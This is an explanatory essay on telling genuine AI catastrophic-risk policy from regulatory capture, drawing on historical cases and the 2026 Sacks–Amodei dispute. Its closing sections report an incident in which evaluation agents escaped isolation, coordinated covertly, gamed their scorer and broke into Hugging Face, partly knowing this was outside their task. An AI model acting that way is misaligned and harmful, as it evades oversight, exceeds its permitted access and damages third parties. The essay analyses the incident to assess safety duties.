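# How to tell whether an AI safety policy reduces catastrophic risk or only serves other interests

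## What separates a policy that reduces catastrophic risk from one that only serves someone's interests?

AI safety policy is the set of laws, standards and agreements that governments and companies use to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of these measures aim to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, a national-scale cyberattack, or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. They can also keep new competitors out of a market, protect companies from lawsuits, or give a government powers it wanted for other reasons. Some may have only these other effects and not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

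Americans were arguing over this question in autumn 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined binding federal rules for the most advanced AI. The heads of OpenAI asked for shared limits the same day, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that it would impose fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and startups cannot. Amodei and Sacks could both be right, since the same rule can lower a risk and shut out a competitor.

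### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophic risk differ widely in scale. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI (reprinted in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a far higher threshold, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk,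 the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would exceed California's financial threshold hundreds of times over, yet it might kill nobody. A policy can protect well against an event of that size and do nothing to prevent one that kills millions, so it helps to know which of the two its defenders have in mind.

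As worded, SB 53's cyberattack provision does not cover a criminal who closely directs the model, and the law excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not list the seizure of power by people who command AI systems, which Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* treats as a serious threat, naming leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely culprits. To cover all these cases, catastrophic risk can be defined as the chance of very large harm from AI, chiefly through biological or cyber attack, loss of human control, or seizure of power.

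Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they disagreed about how severe the risks may become. The report found firmer evidence on particular dangers. Reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks had grown more frequent and detailed, and several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Anyone who says a policy reduces catastrophic risk is therefore making a judgement about probabilities, and to make it honestly they have to explain how the policy would reduce the risk and admit some doubt.

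### The instruments

Most proposals combine a few legal tools. Several of these tools appear in Amodei's November outline, which the Greek outlet InfoCom summarised in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

- Disclosure duties oblige a company to publish or report information. SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.
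- Audits bring in an outsider to check a company's models or its conduct. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
- Licences require permission before a company trains or releases a model. Amodei's outline comes near this, with a power to block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards.
- Liability lets people who suffer harm sue. A liability shield, or safe harbour, protects a company from such suits, often in return for meeting a standard; Amodei's outline would leave companies open to suits even when they comply.
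- Preemption is a federal rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own. Amodei asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed.
- Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad, here chiefly advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The choice of policy tool does not determine whether a measure is sincere or useful. For example, a licence may require passing a demanding test or paying a fee.

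### Regulatory capture

Sacks used "regulatory capture" in its oldest sense, in which established firms support strict rules because the rules keep new firms out. The economist George Stigler described this in 1971, and *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that most commentators on AI still use the term this way. The usual example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites it in an attack on Amodei's first essay.

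Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), wanted a stricter concept of capture. They define it, as quoted in Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, a company that gets its way has not necessarily captured its regulator. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest was, show a pattern of departures from it, and trace them to the industry. Carpenter and Moss doubted that any case, even the Civil Aeronautics Board, met their standard without controversy.

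The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter, in an article that ProMarket republished, suggests measuring an agency's decisions against the intent of the statutes Congress has passed. That works for an agency that drifts from its mandate, but it helps much less with a bill still under debate, because there is no earlier statute to measure the bill against.

Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. Bad policy that no company sought is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a rule that serves the public. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, and the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to judge the public interest in general. Considering only catastrophic risk makes that judgment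 easier, though it leaves out much that people reasonably want from AI law.

Industry pressure can also leave the public with fewer or weaker rules than it would otherwise have had, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this more than rules designed to exclude rivals, which only three of them raised. One of the three thought it too early to worry about competition because AI companies had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason had weakened by September 2026, when the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, reported both companies' calls for caution alongside their potential stock market listings.

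Corrosive capture is easy to miss when it takes the form of a new law. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) feared a federal AI law that would set basic disclosure duties and bar stricter state rules. They compared it to Washington State's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and provided for optional audits, although many campaigners wanted a ban on police use. Microsoft did back the milder option, but a ban might have failed even without its involvement.

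SB 53 shows how hard it is to establish the second condition. In summer 2025, the bill would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Later amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue above which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. TechNet, a trade group, had opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to another Assembly analysis. This sequence suggests that industry pressure may have led to the changes, but the committee had described AI auditing as a nascent industry, so lawmakers may have had their own reasons for waiting. To call the change corrosive capture, a critic would need evidence that pressure caused it and that the public is less safe as a result.

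### When the beneficiary is a state

Capture theory concerns industries, but a government can also gain from a safety measure, even one that no company asked for. It may acquire surveillance powers, control over who uses the strongest models, or an advantage over a foreign rival. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes an accusation of this kind from China's *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Governments can also have an interest in loose rules. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and AI has driven much of the recent growth in the US economy, according to the Associated Press report.

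None of this fits Wei and colleagues' two conditions unless a company brought about the policy. State self-interest needs to be assessed separately, by looking at which powers officials acquire and who can stop them from misusing those powers. A policy can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Restricting the most capable models to a few officials and contractors might make a biological attack less likely, while giving those people the exclusive access that Forethought identifies as a risk factor for a coup.

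### Effect and motive

Much of the dispute confuses what a measure would do with why its supporters want it. Wallach objects to charges of capture for this reason. He argues that, in practice, the charge lets accusers avoid showing why a policy fails the public, because they can dismiss anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. He also criticises a study that inferred capture from an industry's heavy and successful participation in rulemaking, since the industry would have the same record if it had simply had the better arguments.

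In the 2000s Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration, and Congress passed a tobacco control law in 2009. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar presents that law as part of a public health agency's victory over industry resistance. Wallach finds it easy to read Philip Morris's support as a bid to keep upstart competitors out. Both accounts could be true. Even if the company wanted only protection from rivals, whether the law reduced deaths from smoking would still be a separate, empirical question.

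Suspicions about motive can still help readers decide which parts of a policy to check. Someone who wants shelter from competitors, for example, has reason to write exemptions and fees that provide it. Accusers' motives can be suspect too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from corporate actors whose interests the accusations seem to serve. Readers can inspect what a policy's text would do more directly than anyone's reasons for supporting or opposing it.

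### Four combinations

Most measures can be sorted by whether they reduce catastrophic risk and whether they give their backers a private advantage beyond the safety that everybody shares.

| | Its backers gain an advantage | Its backers gain no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces catastrophic risk | AI companies support a duty to guard model weights, the trained parameters of a model, against theft. | Disease researchers with no stake in AI win a rule that developers must block help with designing pathogens. |
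| It does not reduce catastrophic risk | Large companies support a licence that costs a great deal and involves no test of the model. | Lawmakers require developers to publish which languages a model supports. |

Only the expensive licence is a pretextual measure, because its supporters present it as safety policy, it does not reduce catastrophic risk, and it benefits a company or a state. The term describes the result, so the licence would qualify even if its supporters believed in it. The language rule, a minor provision of SB 53, may be useful to customers, but on its own it does not stop attacks or enrich anyone.

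Unlike the language rule, security for model weights both reduces risk and serves someone's interests, as does a great deal of worthwhile policy. Amodei's proposals include such security, which would keep a dangerous model away from thieves and also guard the most valuable thing his company owns. SB 53 is similar. According to its preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, while others reported less consistently. Making the practice compulsory adds little burden for the leaders and obliges the rest to catch up. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave this as a reason for large companies to favour regulation, but a legislature trying to spread a good practice would do the same thing. Finding that a policy benefits someone therefore doesn't settle whether it reduces risk.

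Whether a policy reduces risk depends on what it replaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of some catastrophe over a decade is 2 per cent with no law, 1.8 per cent under a mild federal disclosure rule and 1.2 per cent under strict state laws. If no state has acted, the federal rule lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. But if it replaces strict state laws, it raises the risk by 0.6 points. Supporters who compare the rule with no law and opponents who compare it with state law can therefore disagree about whether it makes anyone safer, even if both calculate correctly.

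A bill can also combine provisions that reduce catastrophic risk with provisions that only serve someone's interests. It may pair a strong reporting duty with a liability shield, and the merits of the duty are no evidence for the shield. It is safer to judge each provision separately, and then ask whether the useful ones could pass without the rest.

For any given proposal, an observer can work through these questions in order:

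1. Who is asking for the measure, who opposes it, and how much does either fact reveal?
2. Which step on the way to a catastrophe would it interrupt?
3. Would its safety rationale survive the scrutiny that courts and trade tribunals apply to such claims?
4. Who would bear the cost, and who would be exempt?
5. Which existing protections, such as state laws or the right to sue, would it remove?
6. Who would verify compliance, and could that person refuse approval?
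7. What new powers would the state acquire, and who could restrain their use?
8. Under what conditions would the answers to these questions mislead?

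## What does it show when AI companies ask to be regulated?

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains their fear with a story about laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them too, because the bars' customers buy from them instead. The regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer.

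Yandle argued that firms want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully written regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public. He found an early case in Magna Carta, which required all cloth woven in England to match the dimensions that London's weavers used. He thought such regulations work best when they also address a widespread public concern.

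Yandle's theory explains how a rule such as closing bars on Sunday gathers support, but not whether the rule makes anyone drink less. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he reported that scholars had applied the theory to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. It fits so many cases partly because some company profits from almost any rule, which makes it a poor test of whether a rule is any good. Yandle's Baptists, who made the moral case for a rule, and his bootleggers, who profited from it, were also different people, whereas Anthropic makes the moral case for AI regulation and might profit from it too.

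### DuPont and Philip Morris

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company resisted regulation for more than a decade. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont changed its position partly because British researchers had discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, the company's own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would deplete ozone, and strict American rules looked likely.

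The company also had a commercial reason. Its main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and it expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much and few competitors to be able to make them. Customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy the old chemicals. DuPont (1986) acknowledged that neither the market nor regulatory policy had given it enough incentive to bring alternatives to market. DuPont still wanted a lenient rule. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, the company told Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis justified unilateral regulation. Smith (1998) found that DuPont explained itself differently to different audiences, which makes its real strategy hard to establish.

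Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000, and later strengthened it into a complete phase-out. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), the treaty has halted 99 per cent of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont profited less than it had hoped because Congress taxed the windfall and restricted some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical.

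The cigarette company Philip Morris similarly fought regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the way to the Supreme Court, then decided in February 2000 to seek it, as *Thank You for Regulating* recounts. Its competitors complained that the law Congress passed in 2009 would strengthen Philip Morris's position as market leader, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. President Obama presented the law as a victory over the tobacco industry's lobbying, but the next morning Philip Morris advertised its support for federal regulation on its home page, as Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009) pointed out.

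Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, credited the law with many strengths. It let the FDA reduce nicotine, required graphic warnings and allowed states to restrict tobacco advertising again. But it exempted products on sale by February 2007 from the premarket approval that new ones would need, and it stopped states from setting their own product standards. It also made the FDA weigh considerations such as the risk of creating a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected this requirement to contribute to years of lawsuits. They thought even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and the company led it.

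The law banned many cigarette flavours but exempted menthol. *Assessment of Menthol and Nonmenthol Cigarette Consumption in the US* reports that the large fall in smoking between 2000 and 2018 was overwhelmingly in non-menthol cigarettes, especially after the law passed. Menthol consumption held comparatively steady. Sales figures cannot prove the exemption caused the difference, and new menthol products were attracting young adults at the time. Still, the FDA's scientific advisers concluded that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health.

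The biggest producer supported both measures, so its support could not have predicted which would work better. How each measure treated the producer's own dangerous product was more informative. The treaty took DuPont's product off the market, while the tobacco law let Philip Morris keep selling its existing brands and made new brands harder to launch. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest checking what a policy exempts before considering who endorses it.

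### How much an endorsement proves

To learn anything from a company's support for a measure, an observer has to know both how often companies support useful measures and how often they support pretextual ones. Statisticians compare the two rates with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose there are 200 safety measures, half of them pretextual and half useful, and that incumbents, the established firms a rule may protect, back 60 per cent of the pretextual measures and 30 per cent of the useful ones. All figures in this example are invented.

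| | Incumbents back it | Incumbents do not back it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretextual measures | 60 | 40 |
| Useful measures | 30 | 70 |

If half of all proposed measures are pretextual, and incumbents back 60 pretextual measures and 30 useful ones, then learning that they back a measure raises the probability that it is pretextual from 50 to 67 per cent. Their support doubles the odds (a likelihood ratio of 2), which is a reason to examine the measure more closely. But rejecting every measure they back would also discard the 30 useful ones.

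The result also depends on how common pretextual measures are to begin with. If only a fifth of all measures were pretextual, the odds would start at 1 to 4, and the same endorsement would raise them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. Endorsements from five companies that share an interest are not five independent pieces of evidence, because whatever persuaded the first company probably persuaded the rest.

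More specific evidence can be much stronger. Suppose that in 30 per cent of pretextual measures and 3 per cent of useful ones, a company has drafted an exemption that only it can use. Such an exemption is then 10 times as likely in a pretextual measure, so finding one raises the probability that a measure is pretextual from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

### What experts saw in 2024

Nobody appears to have counted how often AI companies back each kind of measure. The available evidence is expert opinion, chiefly from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. They found interviewees through professional lists, searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

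In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss. For example, companies warned of an AI race with China or published voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for regulation. The experts named advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9.

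These numbers show which channels the experts considered important, not how much any channel changed policy, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Three discussed competition, and one of them, an economist, thought regulation could hardly add a barrier to entry when training a model already cost billions of dollars.

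At the time, no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. California has since passed SB 53, and the leading companies have far more to protect. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 followed the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The economist's point about training costs still holds where the potential rivals are also very large companies, but it is weaker if a rule also covers small ones.

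### Words and lobbying

Wei and colleagues also observed that many companies support AI regulation much more in public than in private. OpenAI is the best-known example. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider licensing the most capable AI models. The following month Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. It had argued that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Being labeled high-risk would have brought strict legal duties.

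The two positions can be reconciled, because Altman was talking about powerful future models and GPT-3 was weak by comparison. But when he testified, Congress was not close to passing a licensing bill, whereas the European draft contained duties that OpenAI might soon have to meet. Lobbying over an actual text is better evidence of what a company will accept than testimony like Altman's.

Smaller companies lobbied for their own advantage too. Two of the experts told Wei and colleagues that Mistral, a French startup, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, pressed for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the AI Act. An expert also said that industry tried to raise the act's computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen the act's exemption for open-source models.

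Companies also took positions on a specific bill, California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

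Most incumbents opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the idea that it was a scheme to protect them. In the invented table, 40 of the 110 measures that incumbents do not back are pretextual, or 36 per cent, so their opposition should have made observers somewhat less suspicious of the bill. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is harder to interpret. It may have sincerely wanted a single national standard, or it may have found it convenient to favour a federal law that did not exist over a state bill that was close to becoming law. DuPont likewise preferred a treaty to stricter American rules, and the treaty turned out well.

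### The quarrel of 2026

David Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic predates Amodei's two essays on pacing AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces it to May 2025, when he said that worries about uncontrollable AI and job losses were legitimate but that the company was exaggerating them to further an agenda. In October 2025 he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking Amodei's idea of a federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

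In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between governments and industry on the pace of development, and coordination with China. Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI should "go ahead", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes. He argued that the two companies had a duopoly on the most advanced AI, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, an antitrust waiver or a new approval process. He added that slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers wanted predictable models. If they refused, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture or were running an "election-season psyop".

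Sacks wanted product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, CBS News, 2026).

Sacks is right that a company that believes its next model is dangerous doesn't need a law to stop building it. But a company can reasonably want a rule for everyone while refusing to slow down alone, because a rival may take the lead. Sacks accepts this reasoning when the rival is Chinese. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said in the CBS interview, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. To reject it for American rivals, he has to rely on his claim that the two leading companies are too far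 ahead for other domestic companies to catch, and even then each leader would still worry about the other.

Karpf attacked Amodei from the opposite direction. He wanted regulation and agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that, whether or not Amodei's concern was genuine, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf and Sacks cited the same conflict of interest but drew nearly opposite conclusions about how much regulation there should be, so the conflict alone can't settle that question.

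In his November essay, Amodei answered the general charge by saying that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. He also recalled working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he founded the company. That history makes it less likely that he invented the danger to help his business, but it isn't evidence that his proposed law is well designed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi found the company's record mixed. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and at other times has little choice.

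Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, which is part of what Sacks had dared it to do. Sacks still called the plan regulatory capture. He could fairly say that he had asked Anthropic to slow down without also requesting new regulation, and Amodei's essay both announced a delay and requested regulation. But the delay did not depend on Congress passing anything, so it does not fit Sacks's description of a slowdown conditional on regulation.

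### Crying capture

Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. A company can try to defeat a rule it dislikes by denouncing it as favouring its rivals, a tactic some writers call reverse regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues cite Adler's 2021 study of Boston's ride-for-hire industry, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulation. They also question the sincerity of some accusers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 the firm announced that it would support political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

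Sacks is a venture capitalist, and people who invest in startups often gain from light regulation. That doesn't make him wrong, and Anthropic's financial interests don't make Amodei wrong either. A firm that expects a rule to cost it money has reason to attack the rule whether or not it is useful, so the accusation alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should change few minds.

An accusation is more useful when the accuser identifies the provision that would do the damage. The charge of "fear-mongering" can't be checked this way, but the "DMV for AI" jibe implies a prediction about waiting times, which observers can compare with the deadlines and staffing in a bill. They can also check Sacks's later claim that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs startups couldn't afford, by looking at which companies the rule would cover and what compliance would cost them.

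### Signals that cost something

On the weekend of Amodei's September essay, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that Meta was rapidly increasing the share of its efforts devoted to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. His post, as quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, gave no figure or date. A company could publish such a statement whether or not it was worried, so the post is not what economists call a costly signal, an action that would not be worth taking for someone who was only pretending.

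Anthropic's delay fits the term better. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it.

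The cost was probably smaller, since research and sales continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so the products earning money that quarter came out on schedule. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the essay described further sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving the models' capabilities to alignment and safety.

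Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. But METR's published estimate, as WPXI reported, was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

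The best outside support for the claim that the delay was real comes from securities law. On 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but accepts that something was really delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

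The delay also served the company, which has commercial reasons to guard its model weights. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on 30 November, according to WPXI, but nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

The stock listing affects how to read the timing. In October, before the shares went on sale, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business, which might have put buyers off. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei presented the delay as evidence of responsibility. The first disclosure is the stronger signal because Anthropic had a reason to avoid bad news then, although it had little legal choice about disclosing a material risk. The second mostly benefited Anthropic. An earlier decision may have set Anthropic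 back more than either disclosure. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

OpenAI made a similar sacrifice before its own possible listing. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can check a withheld release more easily than a postponed training run because they can see whether a product has gone on sale, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the test results. OpenAI gave up revenue from the model, but it also avoided selling customers an agent that might exceed its instructions and facing the lawsuits that could follow. A company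 with no fear of catastrophe might have made the same decision. The episode is therefore only weak evidence about why OpenAI wants the government to regulate AI, though it is good evidence that the company thought the model was unreliable.

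## Would the measure interrupt a route to catastrophe?

Whatever a company's motives for supporting a law, an observer can judge whether the law would help to prevent a disaster by working through five steps:

1. Name the harm. "AI risk" is too vague to check, but "AI agents outside anyone's control shut down hospital computers" is specific enough.
2. Trace the risk pathway, the sequence of steps from an AI system to that harm.
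3. Find the step on which the measure acts, and explain how it would make that step less likely.
4. Suppose every company complied fully, and ask what could still go wrong.
5. Name something observable that would show the measure working.

Imagining that everyone complies with a rule shows whether it needs better enforcement or could never work. Judging whether it works in practice requires an observable sign other than the absence of catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare with or without the rule.

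A measure's effect on catastrophic risk depends on the whole pathway, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a given year there is a 10 per cent chance that agents escape a test, a 20 per cent chance that escaped agents reach a critical system, and a 50 per cent chance that nobody stops them in time. The chance of disaster is then 1 per cent. If a rule requiring better monitoring cuts the last of these chances to 10 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to 0.2 per cent. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that criminals using a stolen model cause the same disaster, the total falls only from about 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The monitoring rule is still worth having, but its supporters should not claim that it removes four-fifths of the total risk.

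### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

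The isolation failed when agents exploited flaws in an internal OpenAI service, which they used to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

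Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had been set impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI also found a few that refused.

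OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. According to its technical report, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not detect the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

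### Which duty would have applied?

The incident was not a catastrophe by any definition in use, and nobody is known to have died. The concern is that a similar incident with more capable agents could damage something that many lives depend on. A rule could act on any of the causes: training that rewarded some forms of cheating, impossible tasks that the agents kept trying to solve, flaws that let them out, weaknesses in another company's systems, and a failure to notice in time.

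A duty that begins at public release would have come too late. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before deploying it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI had no plans to deploy the model that led the attack. A release report on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, might have warned that it was good at hacking, but would not have governed how OpenAI ran its tests.

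SB 53 also covers some use inside the company. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that large developers must explain how they review risks before using a model extensively in-house. They must also normally send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. It is debatable whether a large batch of tests counts as extensive use. Even if it does, agents got from the restarted tests into Hugging Face within days, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the attack.

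A duty to secure evaluations would have acted directly on the pathway. OpenAI had tools that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim needs some caution because OpenAI made it in August, after improving its monitors with what it had learned from the incident. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or confirm the claims in its report.

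| Duty | Could it have applied in July? | What could go wrong despite full compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report before release | Not to the internal model that led the attack | Any accident during training or testing |
| Assess and report the risks of internal use | Possibly, if testing counts as extensive use | A company describes its tests accurately and runs them without monitors |
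| Monitor and contain models under evaluation | Yes | Agents find an unknown software flaw, or staff see an alert and let the test continue |

OpenAI's experience shows that the weaknesses in the bottom row are real. The company had tested and validated the isolated environment before the agents escaped, so a rule that only required isolation might have changed nothing. The alert in June shows that monitoring also fails if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could require something similar, and an inspector could check how often staff met the deadline. Another useful sign would be the time between an agent's first forbidden action and the company's response. On 8 July, agents regained internet access, and OpenAI didn't notice for 11 days.

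### A law that missed the incident

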